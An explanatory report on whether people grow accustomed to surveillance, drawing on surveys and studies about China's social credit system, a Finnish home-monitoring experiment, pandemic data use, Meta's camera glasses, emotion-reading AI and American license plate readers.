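China's social credit system is a patchwork of programs that reward or penalize people and businesses for their conduct. Someone who ignores a court judgment may be unable to buy a plane ticket, for example, while a volunteer may earn benefits. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) counts 62 local pilot programs in 2022 and notes that the strongest approval comes from wealthier, better-educated and urban residents. Kostka's original 2019 survey article also found stronger approval among older people.

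The age difference matches the one in Europe, where older people are also more tolerant of the state. Trust in the government could explain it, since Kostka reports that young Chinese people trust their government less, and that people with less trust are more likely to reject digital surveillance. But trust doesn't explain the other differences, because wealthier and better-educated Chinese people also trust the government less, yet approve of social credit more.

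Some people in China object openly. Kostka classifies up to 10% of Chinese respondents as "digital doubters" across questions on facial recognition, contact tracing apps and social credit, compared with about 20% in the United States and the United Kingdom and 30% in Germany. When Suzhou promoted a "civility code" as part of its social credit program, the protests were so strong that the city dropped it within days.

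Support for China's social credit system also depends on what people know about it. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao report an experiment on Chinese college students. Students who learned about the system's repressive potential supported it less than students who did not. Reading about its role in keeping social order did not raise support. Some young people's tolerance of the system therefore rested on not knowing how the government could use it, which would not show up in a survey that asks only whether they approve.

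### Preference falsification

Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means misrepresenting one's views in public because of social or political pressure. A Chinese office worker who dislikes facial recognition might tell a survey company that she approves of it, in case her answer reaches her employer or the police. Preference falsification differs from resignation, since a resigned person may freely admit to disliking the technology.

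Researchers try to detect it with questions that hide each person's answer. In a list experiment, they randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees, for example, four harmless statements and reports how many of them they agree with, but not which ones. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support cameras that recognize faces." Then:

share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count in the second group − average count in the first group

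If the averages are 2.5 and 2.1, about 40% agree. Researchers can compare this with the share who agree when asked directly, and a much higher direct figure suggests that people are hiding their views. But with 1,000 people in each group and counts that typically vary by about one statement, chance can move the estimate by about nine points in either direction, compared with about two for a direct question to all 2,000.

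In 2019 Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg published four list experiments on support for the government, conducted in an online survey in China. Support was about 25 percentage points higher when people were asked directly than in the list experiments. If people exaggerated their acceptance of facial recognition by as much, the Chinese figure of 67% would be about 42%, close to Germany's. This is only an illustration, because people may feel freer to criticize facial recognition than the Communist Party.

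Two other results suggest that Chinese respondents do not always hide their views of surveillance. The students who learned about social credit's repressive potential reported lower support for the system, even though a reminder of repression could have frightened them into praising it. In the traffic study, Chinese respondents rated public shaming significantly lower than ordinary AI cameras, even though Chinese authorities have used public shaming. The difference was only about a quarter of a point, so it is weak evidence that they were candid.

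Falsification can also distort comparisons between generations. Robinson and Tannenberg found it most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Wealthy and urban people are also among social credit's strongest supporters in direct surveys, so some of their approval may reflect caution. If young Chinese people exaggerate their support for monitoring more than their elders do, they are less tolerant of state surveillance than their elders by a wider margin than the surveys show.

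## Living with monitoring: a home experiment and the pandemic

Wang and colleagues thought familiarity might explain why Chinese respondents minded AI traffic cameras less than Europeans and Americans did. If living with monitoring makes people accept it, each generation that grows up with more of it should tolerate more. Comparing countries is a poor test, because countries with more cameras differ in many other ways. A group of Finnish researchers ran a better one by installing monitoring equipment and seeing how the same people reacted over time.

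### Ten homes in Finland

*Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012) covers the first six months of the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, a year-long study of ten volunteer households. The researchers installed video cameras with microphones in the homes and logged the use of computers, wireless networks, smartphones, TVs, DVDs and store loyalty cards. According to CNN, the equipment doubled as a media center with a TV and Wi-Fi. Most of the twelve residents were in their twenties and half were students, but one was 60. They answered monthly questionnaires and were interviewed at six and 12 months.

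The system caused all but one of the participants annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger, according to Aalto University's *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012). They disliked being on camera while naked or having sex, and they missed being alone at home. To the researchers' surprise, the computer logging disturbed them as much as the cameras did, partly because it took away the anonymity of their online conversations. Participants most feared that someone would edit the footage to misrepresent them, or show it to the authorities, their friends or their employers. However, the monitoring did not cause mental health problems as severe as depression.

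Participants' privacy concerns leveled off after about three months, and ten of the 12 said they had grown used to the lack of privacy. But one household left at six months, saying the loss of privacy and anonymity had become unbearable.

The researchers attribute the leveling off to changes in what people did, although it looks like habituation. Some participants hid activities from the sensors, and others gave up a favorite activity or moved it out of the home. A few went to internet cafés so the system would not record their searches. Eleven of the 12 changed their behavior in such ways, so at least nine must have done so and also said they were used to the monitoring. Someone who undresses out of view and searches the web elsewhere has less to worry about. Antti Oulasvirta, who led the study, said that nearly everyone kept the intrusion at a level they could tolerate, but that this made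 the home "fragile". An unannounced guest, for example, could upset the new routines.

Concern can therefore level off even if people's reaction to being watched has not weakened. Researchers could test for this by putting sensors in the hiding places too. If concern jumped back up, that would mean people had been avoiding the monitoring rather than getting used to it.

### What twelve volunteers can show

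If researchers had picked these 12 people at random and 10 of them got used to the monitoring, the true share in the population could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The real uncertainty is greater because the participants had answered an internet advertisement, and people who hate the idea of a camera in the bedroom would not have applied.

The participants also knew who was watching and could leave. The researchers found that just explaining who was behind the monitoring and what they wanted made it seem less threatening. A university team ran the study, so the results may not apply to monitoring by governments or companies. All ten homes had sensors, which left no unmonitored households to show how much worry about any new arrangement fades by itself. Most participants were in their twenties, so the experiment cannot compare generations.

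The participants were relaxed enough about cameras at home to volunteer, which weakens the finding that people got used to the monitoring. It strengthens the finding that people hid from it, since even these volunteers changed their daily lives to avoid the cameras. Oulasvirta told CNN that people who buy an internet-connected TV "get surveillance on top of it" without having volunteered.

### Three reasons nobody complains

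Suppose a landlord puts an AI camera in a hallway, and five years later none of the tenants complain about it. They may have stopped noticing it (habituation). They may still dislike it but think complaining is pointless (resignation). Or they may have moved in after the landlord installed it and taken it for granted (a shifting baseline).

The term comes from the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly, who noticed in 1995 that each generation of researchers judged the decline of fish stocks against the levels at the start of their own careers. Each decline therefore looked modest, even though the total was devastating. Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* gives the example of a young fisherman who thinks a few scrawny sardines are a natural catch, while an old one remembers an ocean full of giant fish.

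Schneier on Security's *Online Privacy and Overfishing* (2024), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, applies this idea to surveillance. Microsoft caught state-backed hackers using its AI tools, which suggested that it monitored its users. Some people objected to calling this spying, since everyone expects a cloud company to monitor what its customers do. Schneier and Raghavan argue that this expectation results from a shifted baseline, because people once controlled their own computers and their software did not report back to anyone. The Tech (2010), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's student newspaper, had already used the comparison with fishing to explain why students were more relaxed about personal information than their parents.

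A shifting baseline works through younger cohorts replacing older ones, so it can happen without anyone changing their mind. The shift would be slow, and a study that followed the same people would miss it. This mechanism is therefore the most likely to weaken limits on surveillance over several generations without anyone noticing.

But Schneier and Raghavan offer an analogy, not data on attitudes, and the survey evidence is mixed. The 25-year-olds of 2008 were less willing to state their income online than those of 2001, and young Americans were warier of government monitoring than their elders in both 2013 and 2026. If the baseline fell with each generation, we would expect the opposite. Young Estonians, Portuguese and Swedes were more tolerant than their elders of companies collecting their data, which fits the idea better, although some were resigned to it. If baselines are shifting,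 they are probably shifting for commercial monitoring and not for state monitoring.

Schneier and Raghavan's remedy does not depend on settling this. Fisheries scientists now work out what a healthy ocean would look like and base their recommended catch limits on that, instead of comparing this decade with the last. Schneier and Raghavan want regulators to decide on a healthy level of privacy in the same way. One difficulty is that people disagree about how much privacy is enough, whereas scientists can estimate how many fish a population needs to sustain itself.

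### Counting the resigned

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe resignation as a rational response to companies' surveillance of consumers and argue that routine corporate practices encourage this resignation. Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, similarly say that institutions cultivate the acceptance of data collection as inevitable.

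Marketers have a more flattering explanation for why people hand over their data, which is that they consider it a fair trade for discounts and better service. Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2016), in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, tested this with a 2015 telephone survey of about 1,500 American internet users. They counted people as resigned if they agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and also that they had come to accept having little. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, repeated much of this in 2022 with 2,014 internet users. The table combines their results with the 2015 figures in Penn Today's *Penn Study*:

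| Answer (%) | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned (agrees with both statements) | 58 | 74 |
| A discount does not make it fair for companies to collect information without my knowing | 91 | 88 |
| Free Wi-Fi does not make it fair for a store to monitor what I do online there | 71 | 68 |
| It is not okay for a store to use my information to build a picture of me and improve its service | 55 | 61 |

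Resignation rose by 16 points over the seven years, while objections to the trades hardly changed. Two of the objections fell by three points, which could be due to chance. The third, to a store building a picture of its customers, rose by six points, and that rise was probably not due to chance. If Americans had been growing more tolerant of commercial monitoring, all three objections should have fallen.

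Some of the rise in resignation may come from changes in method. In 2015 interviewers asked the questions by telephone, while in 2022 nearly everyone answered online. The 2023 report also gives the statement about having little control as "come to accept" in its text and "come to believe" in its table of results. People can believe they have little control without accepting it, so the "believe" version is easier to agree with.

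The measure is also cruder than it sounds. In 2022, 91% of people wanted control and 79% thought they had little. With figures that high, at least 70% had to agree with both statements, and 72% would have if the two answers were unrelated. The actual figure, 74%, is barely higher. The measure mostly counts people who think they have little control, and is a poor guide to how much that bothers them.

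The researchers also described a supermarket that offered discounts in return for personal information, and 47% of respondents said they would accept. Of those who accepted, 81% were resigned. Turow and colleagues conclude that people who give up data are far more likely to be resigned than to believe in the trade. But about 68% of those who did not accept must also have been resigned, since 74% of all respondents were. Roughly half of resigned people said they would accept, compared with about a third of everyone else, so resignation seems to make people more willing to hand over data.

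About half of those who accepted the deal also believed in such trades, so at least 31% of those who accepted both believed in the trade and were resigned. A shopper can think a discount is a reasonable price for data and also feel that the store would get the data anyway.

Ignorance doesn't explain the disclosures well either. In 2015, people who knew more about how marketers could use their data were more likely to accept the discounts. This counts against the suggestion by Hoofnagle and colleagues that young people disclosed so much in 2009 because they overestimated their legal protection, although the two surveys asked about different situations.

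In 2022, 69% of adults up to 35 were resigned, compared with 80% of those over 75. Young people may have been less resigned because fewer of them wanted control, as a shifting baseline would predict, or because more of them thought they had it. These figures don't distinguish between the two explanations, and only the first would make young people easier to monitor.

### How to tell them apart

Silence in the hallway could come from any of the three causes, but the tenants would answer questions differently, and they would vote differently if the landlord let them decide whether to keep the camera:

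| Cause of silence | Tenants who were there before the camera | Tenants who grew up with such cameras and moved in later | A vote on removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Bothered at first, then less each month | Hardly bothered, because they are already used to them | Those who stopped noticing it see little reason to vote, though some may still object in principle |
| Resignation | Still bothered, but see no point in complaining | Also bothered, if they expect to have no say | Many vote to remove it |
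| Shifting baseline | Still think it abnormal | Never thought it abnormal | Long-standing tenants vote to remove it and newcomers to keep it |

Habituation and a shifting baseline look the same among the newcomers, so a researcher would need to follow the long-standing tenants, ideally starting before the cameras went in. Newcomers could also differ because people who dislike cameras may avoid renting there. A landlord with many buildings could solve this problem by randomly choosing which ones get cameras first.

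The best way to tell whether people are resigned to monitoring or content with it is to give them an easy and effective way to refuse, because only resigned people have a reason to use it. The same test helps in studying the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but give their data away. Refusing must also have few drawbacks. If tenants can escape the camera only by moving out, those who stay may be unable to afford another apartment.

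### When behavior changes but opinion doesn't

A chilling effect is a change in lawful behavior caused by the possibility that someone is watching. For example, a person might stop searching for information about a disease in case an insurer finds out. The Finnish participants who gave up a favorite activity at home showed this effect, even though most of them said they had got used to the monitoring. Asking them only whether the cameras still bothered them would have missed it. The lower turnout among East Germans from heavily watched counties may be a longer-lasting example.

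Some reactions to being watched are involuntary. The University of Technology Sydney (2024) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Kiley Seymour and colleagues measured how quickly 54 people noticed a face shown to one eye while patterns flashed in front of the other. The patterns briefly keep the face out of awareness. The 24 participants whom the researchers watched on closed-circuit television noticed faces faster than the 30 who were not watched. A separate experiment with 42 people ruled out the explanation that participants were trying to give the researchers the result they wanted.

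Seymour called this the first direct evidence that being watched also causes an involuntary response. If so, people could honestly say that a camera doesn't bother them while still reacting to it. The experiment was small and did not test whether the reaction fades after months of living with cameras. A faster response to faces is also very different from avoiding a protest or a search term.

### Americans during the pandemic

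In 2020 governments began collecting data on people's movements, contacts and health to slow the spread of COVID-19. If exposure to monitoring produced general tolerance, people should have become more accepting of other government uses of their data. Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles (2022), in *Ctrl-Shift*, looked for this effect in surveys of 6,676 Americans from June 2019, May and June 2020, and June 2021. Respondents said whether each of four uses of data unrelated to the virus was acceptable.

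The researchers reported the changes as odds ratios. The odds of accepting are the share who accept divided by the share who don't, and:

odds ratio = odds of accepting in the later year ÷ odds of accepting in the earlier year

A ratio below 1 means that acceptance fell. If half of people accepted a practice at first, a ratio of 0.68 would lower that to about 40%, and a ratio of 2.04 would raise it to about 67%. The ratios in the table allow for differences in age, gender, race, education and party:

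| Use of data | 2019 to 2020 | 2020 to 2021 | 2019 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government collects data on all Americans to find possible terrorists | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| DNA testing companies share customers' data with police to solve crimes | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Fitness app shares users' data with heart disease researchers | 1.26 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| Social media company monitors posts for signs of depression, to offer help | 2.18 | 0.95 | 2.04 |

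Acceptance of government and police uses fell, and acceptance of health uses rose. No change between 2020 and 2021 was statistically significant, so the shifts from the year before seem to have lasted. The health uses in these questions involved companies, so people became more accepting of some commercial monitoring while becoming less accepting of state monitoring.

The main weakness is that the 2019 answers came from Pew's randomly recruited panel, while the 2020 and 2021 answers came from Cint, a company that also recruits through online advertisements and frequent flyer programs. Careless respondents who say yes to everything could explain part of the rise in acceptance of health uses. They cannot explain the fall in acceptance of government uses, but other differences between the panels might. The changes lasted into 2021, but they would have done so even if a difference between the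 panels had caused them.

Goetzen and colleagues suggest that Americans became less accepting of government uses because they trusted the government and police less after the 2020 protests against police violence and a confused response to the virus. They also suggest that infectious disease may have replaced terrorism as the public's main worry, which would explain why people became more willing to share health data. They don't claim to have shown that the pandemic caused any of the changes.

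Republicans were more accepting than Democrats of government data collection against terrorism in 2019 and 2020, under Donald Trump, but less accepting in June 2021, a few months after Joe Biden took office. The 2020 and 2021 surveys used the same panel, so the change of panel can't explain the reversal. It resembles the party split in the 2013 polls on the NSA.

Age differences also changed quickly. In 2019, the odds that people 65 and over would accept sharing DNA data with police were about twice those of people under 30, but by 2020 there was no reliable difference. Either older people changed their minds or the panels had recruited different kinds of older people.

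These surveys give no sign that the pandemic made Americans more tolerant of state monitoring in general. They ended in June 2021, during the emergency, so they can't show whether any changes lasted. The results may also not apply to other countries. Goetzen and colleagues cite a study in which Australians became less concerned during the pandemic about how organizations used their personal data.

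In one cited study, participants agreed that the benefits of sharing data with the government during the pandemic outweighed the risks, but most doubted that the government would delete the data or use it only against the virus. Events in Singapore partly justified that doubt.

### TraceTogether

Singapore launched its contact tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones running it exchanged Bluetooth signals with others nearby, so health officials could find people who had been close to someone infected. The government later handed out small tokens that did the same thing. Ministers assured the public that officials would use the data only for contact tracing.

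In January 2021, when most residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations under existing law. The government then acknowledged that the police had already sought it in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament passed a law in February that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. The law reduced the police's existing power but still allowed more uses of the data than originally promised. The government ended the program in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data, apart from records relating to the murder case.

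The number of people using TraceTogether is weak evidence of how many approved of it, since many public places came to require the app or a token for entry. Someone who objected to police access but needed to buy groceries would have been counted as a user, just like a supporter. The public reaction in January 2021 is better evidence. Many Singaporeans still objected when the system's purpose changed, even after living with it for ten months, and their objections led to a legal limit within weeks.

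## Camera glasses and emotion-reading AI

Singaporeans had to judge contact tracing during an emergency. Camera glasses offer a test of whether people get used to monitoring in ordinary times, because companies have launched them twice, about ten years apart. If the public had become more tolerant in between, the second launch should have met less resistance than the first.

People have objected to small cameras before. In 1888 George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a hand-held camera that amateurs could use without a tripod or a darkroom, and newspapers soon complained about "Kodak fiends" who photographed strangers. In 1890 the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued in the Harvard Law Review that snapshots and gossip columns had invaded "the sacred precincts of private and domestic life", and that the law should protect a right to be let alone. Americans got used to amateur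 cameras, but the idea of a legal right to privacy spread and the rules on using photographs tightened. In 1903 New York banned the use of a person's picture in advertising without consent.

### Google Glass

Google Glass was a thin frame with a small screen above the right eye and a camera beside it. Google began selling it in 2013 for $1,500 to volunteers it called Explorers, and in 2014 to anyone in the United States. A Seattle bar, the 5 Point Cafe, banned it before most of its customers could buy one. Las Vegas casinos later banned it too, and in 2014 the trade associations for American cinemas and film studios agreed to keep wearable recording devices out of theaters. People called wearers "Glassholes", a word Google used when it asked its customers not to be creepy or rude. Google also refused to approve facial recognition apps for the device. It ended consumer sales in January 2015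 but sold Glass to businesses for several more years.

Polls at the time were mostly unfavorable. In a 2014 survey of about 1,000 Americans by Toluna, a market research company, 72% said privacy concerns put them off wearing Glass. The same year, 53% of Americans told Pew that it would be a change for the worse if most people wore devices that constantly showed them information about the world around them, while 37% said it would be a change for the better.

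### Meta's glasses

Meta brought the idea back with Ray-Ban Stories in 2021 and the Ray-Ban Meta in 2023. Millions of people now buy smart glasses each year, and Meta's are by far the most popular, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). The consumer review site Security.org surveyed 1,096 American adults in July 2026 for its *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026). About 5% owned camera glasses, which would be 13.4 million adults nationwide. That may be too high, because careless respondents can inflate the share of people giving a rare answer.

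The two products differ in ways that matter for the comparison:

| | Google Glass | Meta's glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,500 | From $299 since June 2026 |
| Appearance | Obvious screen above one eye | Like ordinary glasses |
| Facial recognition | Google refused to approve such apps | Meta put code for it in an app, then removed it |
| Consumer sales | Ended in less than two years | Millions a year across all brands |

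A white light on the front of Meta's glasses blinks while they record, according to Fortune (2026). The light does little for bystanders who don't know to look for it, and only 20% of adults in Security.org's survey were very confident that they could recognize smart glasses in public. Of the 103 owners Security.org also questioned, 4% always told people nearby that they were recording, while 46% rarely or never did.

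Huck's *The UK government is considering a smart glasses ban* reports that several women have found covertly filmed videos of themselves online. More than 70 people, including buyers and people the glasses recorded, have sued Meta over intimate images, according to The News International's *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns* (2026). A compendium by the G7 data protection authorities (2026) mentions a growing number of reports that content reviewers may see intimate footage. The glasses therefore combine two kinds of monitoring, since a stranger films and a company may receive the footage.

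Facial recognition would let a wearer learn a stranger's name as well as film them. In March 2026 a coalition including the Consumer Federation of America (2026) urged Meta to abandon plans to add it to its glasses. In early June researchers found facial recognition code in the glasses' phone app, which was already on millions of phones. Meta removed the code days after WIRED reported the finding (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026, *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*). Wearers can still use other companies' software. Two Harvard students had already shown that live footage from the glasses, combined with publicly available tools, could identify strangers within seconds.

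### Bans and proposed laws

New York barred glasses that can record from its more than 1,240 courthouses starting July 20, 2026, the first statewide ban of its kind. Wetherspoons, a British chain of over 800 pubs, banned Meta's glasses in August, according to PetaPixel's *UK Venues Ban Meta Smart Glasses En Masse* (2026). Even DEF CON, a hackers' conference, reportedly banned such glasses, with no exceptions for prescription pairs.

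Not all such bans are evidence of concern about privacy. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta smart glasses* that cinemas, American schools and Immigration and Customs Enforcement have all restricted the glasses for unrelated reasons, and that the cinema rule dates from 2014. Courts have long restricted cameras of every kind.

Lawmakers have moved more slowly than pubs. A Pennsylvania bill would require a visible recording light that the wearer cannot disable. Norway's responsible minister, Karianne Tung, plans stricter rules that may include a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, according to OECD's *Norway Plans Stricter Regulation of AI-Enabled Smart Glasses to Protect Privacy* (2026). Le360's *Smart glasses could face tighter rules over privacy concerns* reports that Tung told reporters the trend also covered earbuds and caps with built-in cameras and microphones. The British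 government was considering limits on sales, according to TechRadar's *Putting the 'ban' in Meta Ray-Ban*.

A total ban would also take the glasses away from people who depend on them. Meta has donated 15,000 pairs to Vision Ireland for people who are blind or have low vision, according to The Irish Times (2026). The newspaper also covered a new campaign to stop mass-market sales in Ireland and the UK.

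Organized opposition may be smaller than the headlines suggest. A UK Parliament petition against covert filming, open until December 9, 2026, had 8,279 signatures, short of the 10,000 that require a government response.

### Did the norm move?

Sales of the second device suggest that people have become more accepting, despite the bans. Buyers can be more accepting while other people still object, since about 95% of American adults encounter these glasses only as bystanders. Sales are also weak evidence of a change in norms, because someone who refused to pay $1,500 for a face-worn computer in 2013 might have been willing even then to pay $299 for sunglasses that take pictures.

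People seem to justify the bans by applying the old norm to a new device. Tim Martin, who runs Wetherspoons, described a general code in pubs that "you can't film customers or employees without their permission". His pubs have security cameras, but he says legislation strictly controls that footage. He objects to secret filming by other customers. Customers who have accepted a fixed camera above the bar for 20 years may still not accept camera glasses on someone at the next table.

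No pollster seems to have asked about both devices in the same words. The closest match to Toluna's 72% comes from Security.org's 2026 survey, in which 56% of people unlikely to buy smart glasses gave privacy as a reason. The 16-point difference is weak evidence of a fall in concern, because the 2026 question went only to unlikely buyers, who could choose several reasons (67% chose price). Also in 2026, 72% of adults were at least somewhat worried about someone secretly recording them in public. That question is about being recorded rather than wearing the device, so the match with Toluna's figure is a coincidence and does not show that opinion stayed the same.

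British polls have the same problem. In September 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 7,972 adults whether they were interested in buying smart glasses, and only 22% were. The question mentioned directions, messages and phone calls, but no camera. In 2026, YouGov asked whether people would support or oppose a ban in public spaces, and defined the glasses by their built-in cameras and internet connection. It published that question on March 3 and again, as *Would you support or oppose a ban on smart glasses* (2026), on December 3. Because the wording stayed the same, the answers about a ban can be compared with each other, but not with the answers about buying. Someone could have no interest in owning the glasses and still oppose a ban.

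### Who minds camera glasses most?

Young Americans seem to mind camera glasses at least as much as older Americans do. In the Security.org survey, 15% of adults aged 18 to 29 said the glasses had led them to change their behavior in public, compared with 8% of all adults. If people under 30 made up about a fifth of the sample, the figure for older adults was about 6%. Among people unlikely to buy the glasses, the share citing privacy as a reason also fell with age.

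This evidence has two weaknesses. At most about 220 respondents were under 30, and the sample came from an online research platform. Few respondents reported changing their behavior, so careless answers could have inflated that figure. The finding about reasons for not buying is more robust because many respondents cited privacy.

Young people also have more practice spotting the glasses. About 66% of those under 30 were at least somewhat confident that they could recognize a pair, compared with 29% of people 60 and over. Being in a video that spreads online is also a more familiar danger to them. *Recording smart glasses are making students feel watched* (2026), from the youth marketing newsletter YPulse, reports that students worry about how they sound in class discussions and about being judged online. These are reasons to expect an age effect or a reaction to present conditions.

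About 85% of adults favored a law requiring a visible sign of recording, and 4% opposed it.

### Software that reads emotions

Emotion-reading software infers how people feel from their faces, voices, movements or signals such as heart rate. Researchers call this non-conscious data collection, because people do not choose to give off these signals and can hardly suppress them. The Finnish volunteers who lived with cameras at home could move a private activity elsewhere, but people give off these signals wherever they go.

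Andrew McStay, a British media scholar, included a survey of about 2,000 British adults in a 2016 article on advertising screens that read the faces of passersby. About half said they were not OK with the practice in any form. About three in ten were OK with it if the data could not identify them, and fewer than one in ten would accept it even if the data could. About four in five of those who accepted it therefore did so on condition of anonymity, which passersby cannot check. Younger adults were more open to the practice than older ones.

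For a 2022 article, Manh-Tung Ho, Peter Mantello and colleagues surveyed 1,015 members of Generation Z, aged 18 to 27, from 48 countries, and considered data collection by governments and companies separately. The survey can show which young people accept emotion-reading AI, but not whether they accept it more than their parents' generation does, because it included no older people.

Acceptance of emotion-reading AI depends heavily on who benefits. In a 2022 Pew survey, about 70% of Americans opposed employers using AI to analyze workers' facial expressions, and 9% favored it. The European Union has since banned software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. But Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports broad support for AI agents that respond to emotional cues, based on forums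 with 300 Americans and 250 Indians. Participants discussed the subject before answering, so the results reflect considered opinion rather than current public opinion. Meta, which sells wearable devices, collaborated on the forums.

The two results are compatible because an assistant that notices its owner is upset serves the person whose feelings it reads, while an employer's software serves the employer. Participants in both countries also gave the most support to letting users control when a device senses its surroundings. That control belongs to the wearer, however, and the forums' summary includes no comparable finding for bystanders.

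Young adults are the most willing to tell software how they feel. One in five Americans under 30 uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of people 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). These users choose to disclose their feelings, so their use of chatbots doesn't show that they accept software that infers emotions from their faces. The company may end up with similar information either way, and people who get used to telling chatbots how they feel may object less to emotion-reading software, though none of these surveys tests that.

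### Young people's wariness of AI

If young people simply liked AI more than their elders, they would probably welcome sensors that use it. In the United States they don't like it more. The table combines Pew's February 2026 figures with the June 2026 figures in Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026):

| Answer (%) | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (June) | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |
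| AI will affect society negatively over 20 years (February) | 48 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Not sure how AI will affect society (February) | 8 | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| Uses AI chatbots | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Has a smartwatch | 44 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Has a smart speaker | 33 | 41 | 36 | 24 |
| Has a doorbell with AI features | 18 | 23 | 18 | 14 |

Part of the age gap in views about the effect on society arises because older people were more often unsure. Among those with an opinion, 52% of the youngest and 44% of the oldest expected a negative effect, a gap of eight points instead of 13.

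Concern among adults under 30 rose by 24 points from 2021, when it was about 31%. Among older Americans most of the rise came in the first two years, but among the young it has continued, according to Pew Research Center. Newcomers can't account for this. Only five of the 12 birth years in the 2026 group had been too young for the 2021 group. If the other seven had stayed at 31%, then:

share of newcomers who would have to be concerned = (55 − 7/12 × 31) ÷ 5/12 ≈ 89%

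That is far above the figure for any age group, so many of the same people must have become more concerned. This change within cohorts could stop or reverse as quickly as it began.

*Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports on an August survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 that the research firm Generation Lab ran for Axios. In it, 71% said they were as comfortable with AI as a year earlier or more so. That figure includes anyone who disliked AI in 2025 and dislikes it just as much in 2026, so it does not necessarily contradict Pew's findings. At most 29% had become less comfortable over the year. Talev still describes the mood as suspicion, mistrust and fatalism, and 27% of respondents believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI.

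In Norway, by contrast, *Meta Ray Ban Smart Glasses* compares national surveys of 1,290 people in 2020 and 1,086 in 2026 and finds that attitudes to AI grew more positive, especially among the young. The Norwegian and American questions differ, and the Norwegian series began before chatbots were common. Even so, the contrast is evidence against the idea that growing up with AI produces the same attitude everywhere.

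### Does dislike of AI extend to its sensors?

Much of young Americans' concern about AI is about jobs rather than monitoring. In June 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to take away jobs over the next two decades, according to Axios. When YouGov asked that month about government monitoring of smart-home data, young people were no more opposed than older people, although they were more likely to want a ban on police use of facial recognition.

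Ownership is also a poor guide to attitudes. Adults under 30 are less likely than people in their 30s and 40s to have AI doorbells and speakers, but many of them rent, live with their parents or have less money. Adults under 30 are also the heaviest users of chatbots and the most pessimistic about AI, so disliking a technology doesn't stop people from using it.

The Norwegian study, which comes closest to a direct test, examined who would use technology that warns them when smart glasses are recording nearby. The predictors included general attitudes to AI and concerns about corporate data abuse, fake news and propaganda. Norwegians became friendlier to AI, but a majority still had concerns about its effects on society, including corporate data abuse. People could support Tung's planned rules on the glasses without disliking AI.

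## License plate readers in America and facial recognition in Britain

Police cameras are a better test than camera glasses of whether public opinion can limit surveillance. Elected officials usually decide whether the local police get new cameras, but the public has no say in whether a stranger buys camera glasses. In 2026 many Americans turned against AI cameras that read license plates, while most people in Britain have so far accepted police cameras that recognize faces.

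### What the American cameras record

An automated license plate reader photographs every vehicle that passes and turns the plate into text that police can search. Seets (2026), in *What We Know*, traces the technology to Britain in the mid-1970s, where its developers meant it for terrorism investigations. A network of readers can show where a car has been over days or weeks.

The largest American supplier of license plate readers is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017. It began by selling cameras to homeowners' associations, according to the analytics firm Infegy. Its cameras also record a car's make, model, color and alterations, which helps police when a witness did not note the plate number.

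Police use the readers in two ways. They can load a list of wanted plates and get an alert when one passes, or search stored records to see where a vehicle has been. The alerts can be unreliable. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) cites a California police department's 2024 analysis, which found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent. The cameras could misread a far smaller share of all plates and still produce this result. If one car in 10,000 were wanted, and the software mistook one ordinary plate in 4,000 for a wanted one, it would send about 2.5 false alerts for every correct one, so about 71% of its alerts would be false.

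Each police department controls its own cameras but can let other departments search them, and Flock encourages this. Departments often search thousands of networks nationwide even when they have no reason to think a car has left the area, according to *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In Dallas, which has 670 Flock cameras, searches by outside agencies that included the city's network rose by more than 41% from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, while Dallas police searched at about the same rate as before, according to Officer.com's *Poll: Would Flock Camera Limits Hurt Law Enforcement?* Dallas drivers are therefore subject to decisions by police departments that Dallas voters don't control.

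In July 2026 Flock claimed to have more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states. By August, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*, volunteers had mapped 133,607 readers of all brands on the website DeFlock, about 110,000 of them Flock's. The cameras capture billions of plates a month. Two billion a month would be about seven records for each of the country's nearly 300 million registered vehicles.

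### A reversal within a year

In August 2026 YouGov surveyed 20,000 Americans and found that 46% opposed Flock's cameras in their communities and 38% supported them. A majority had supported them a year earlier, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*.

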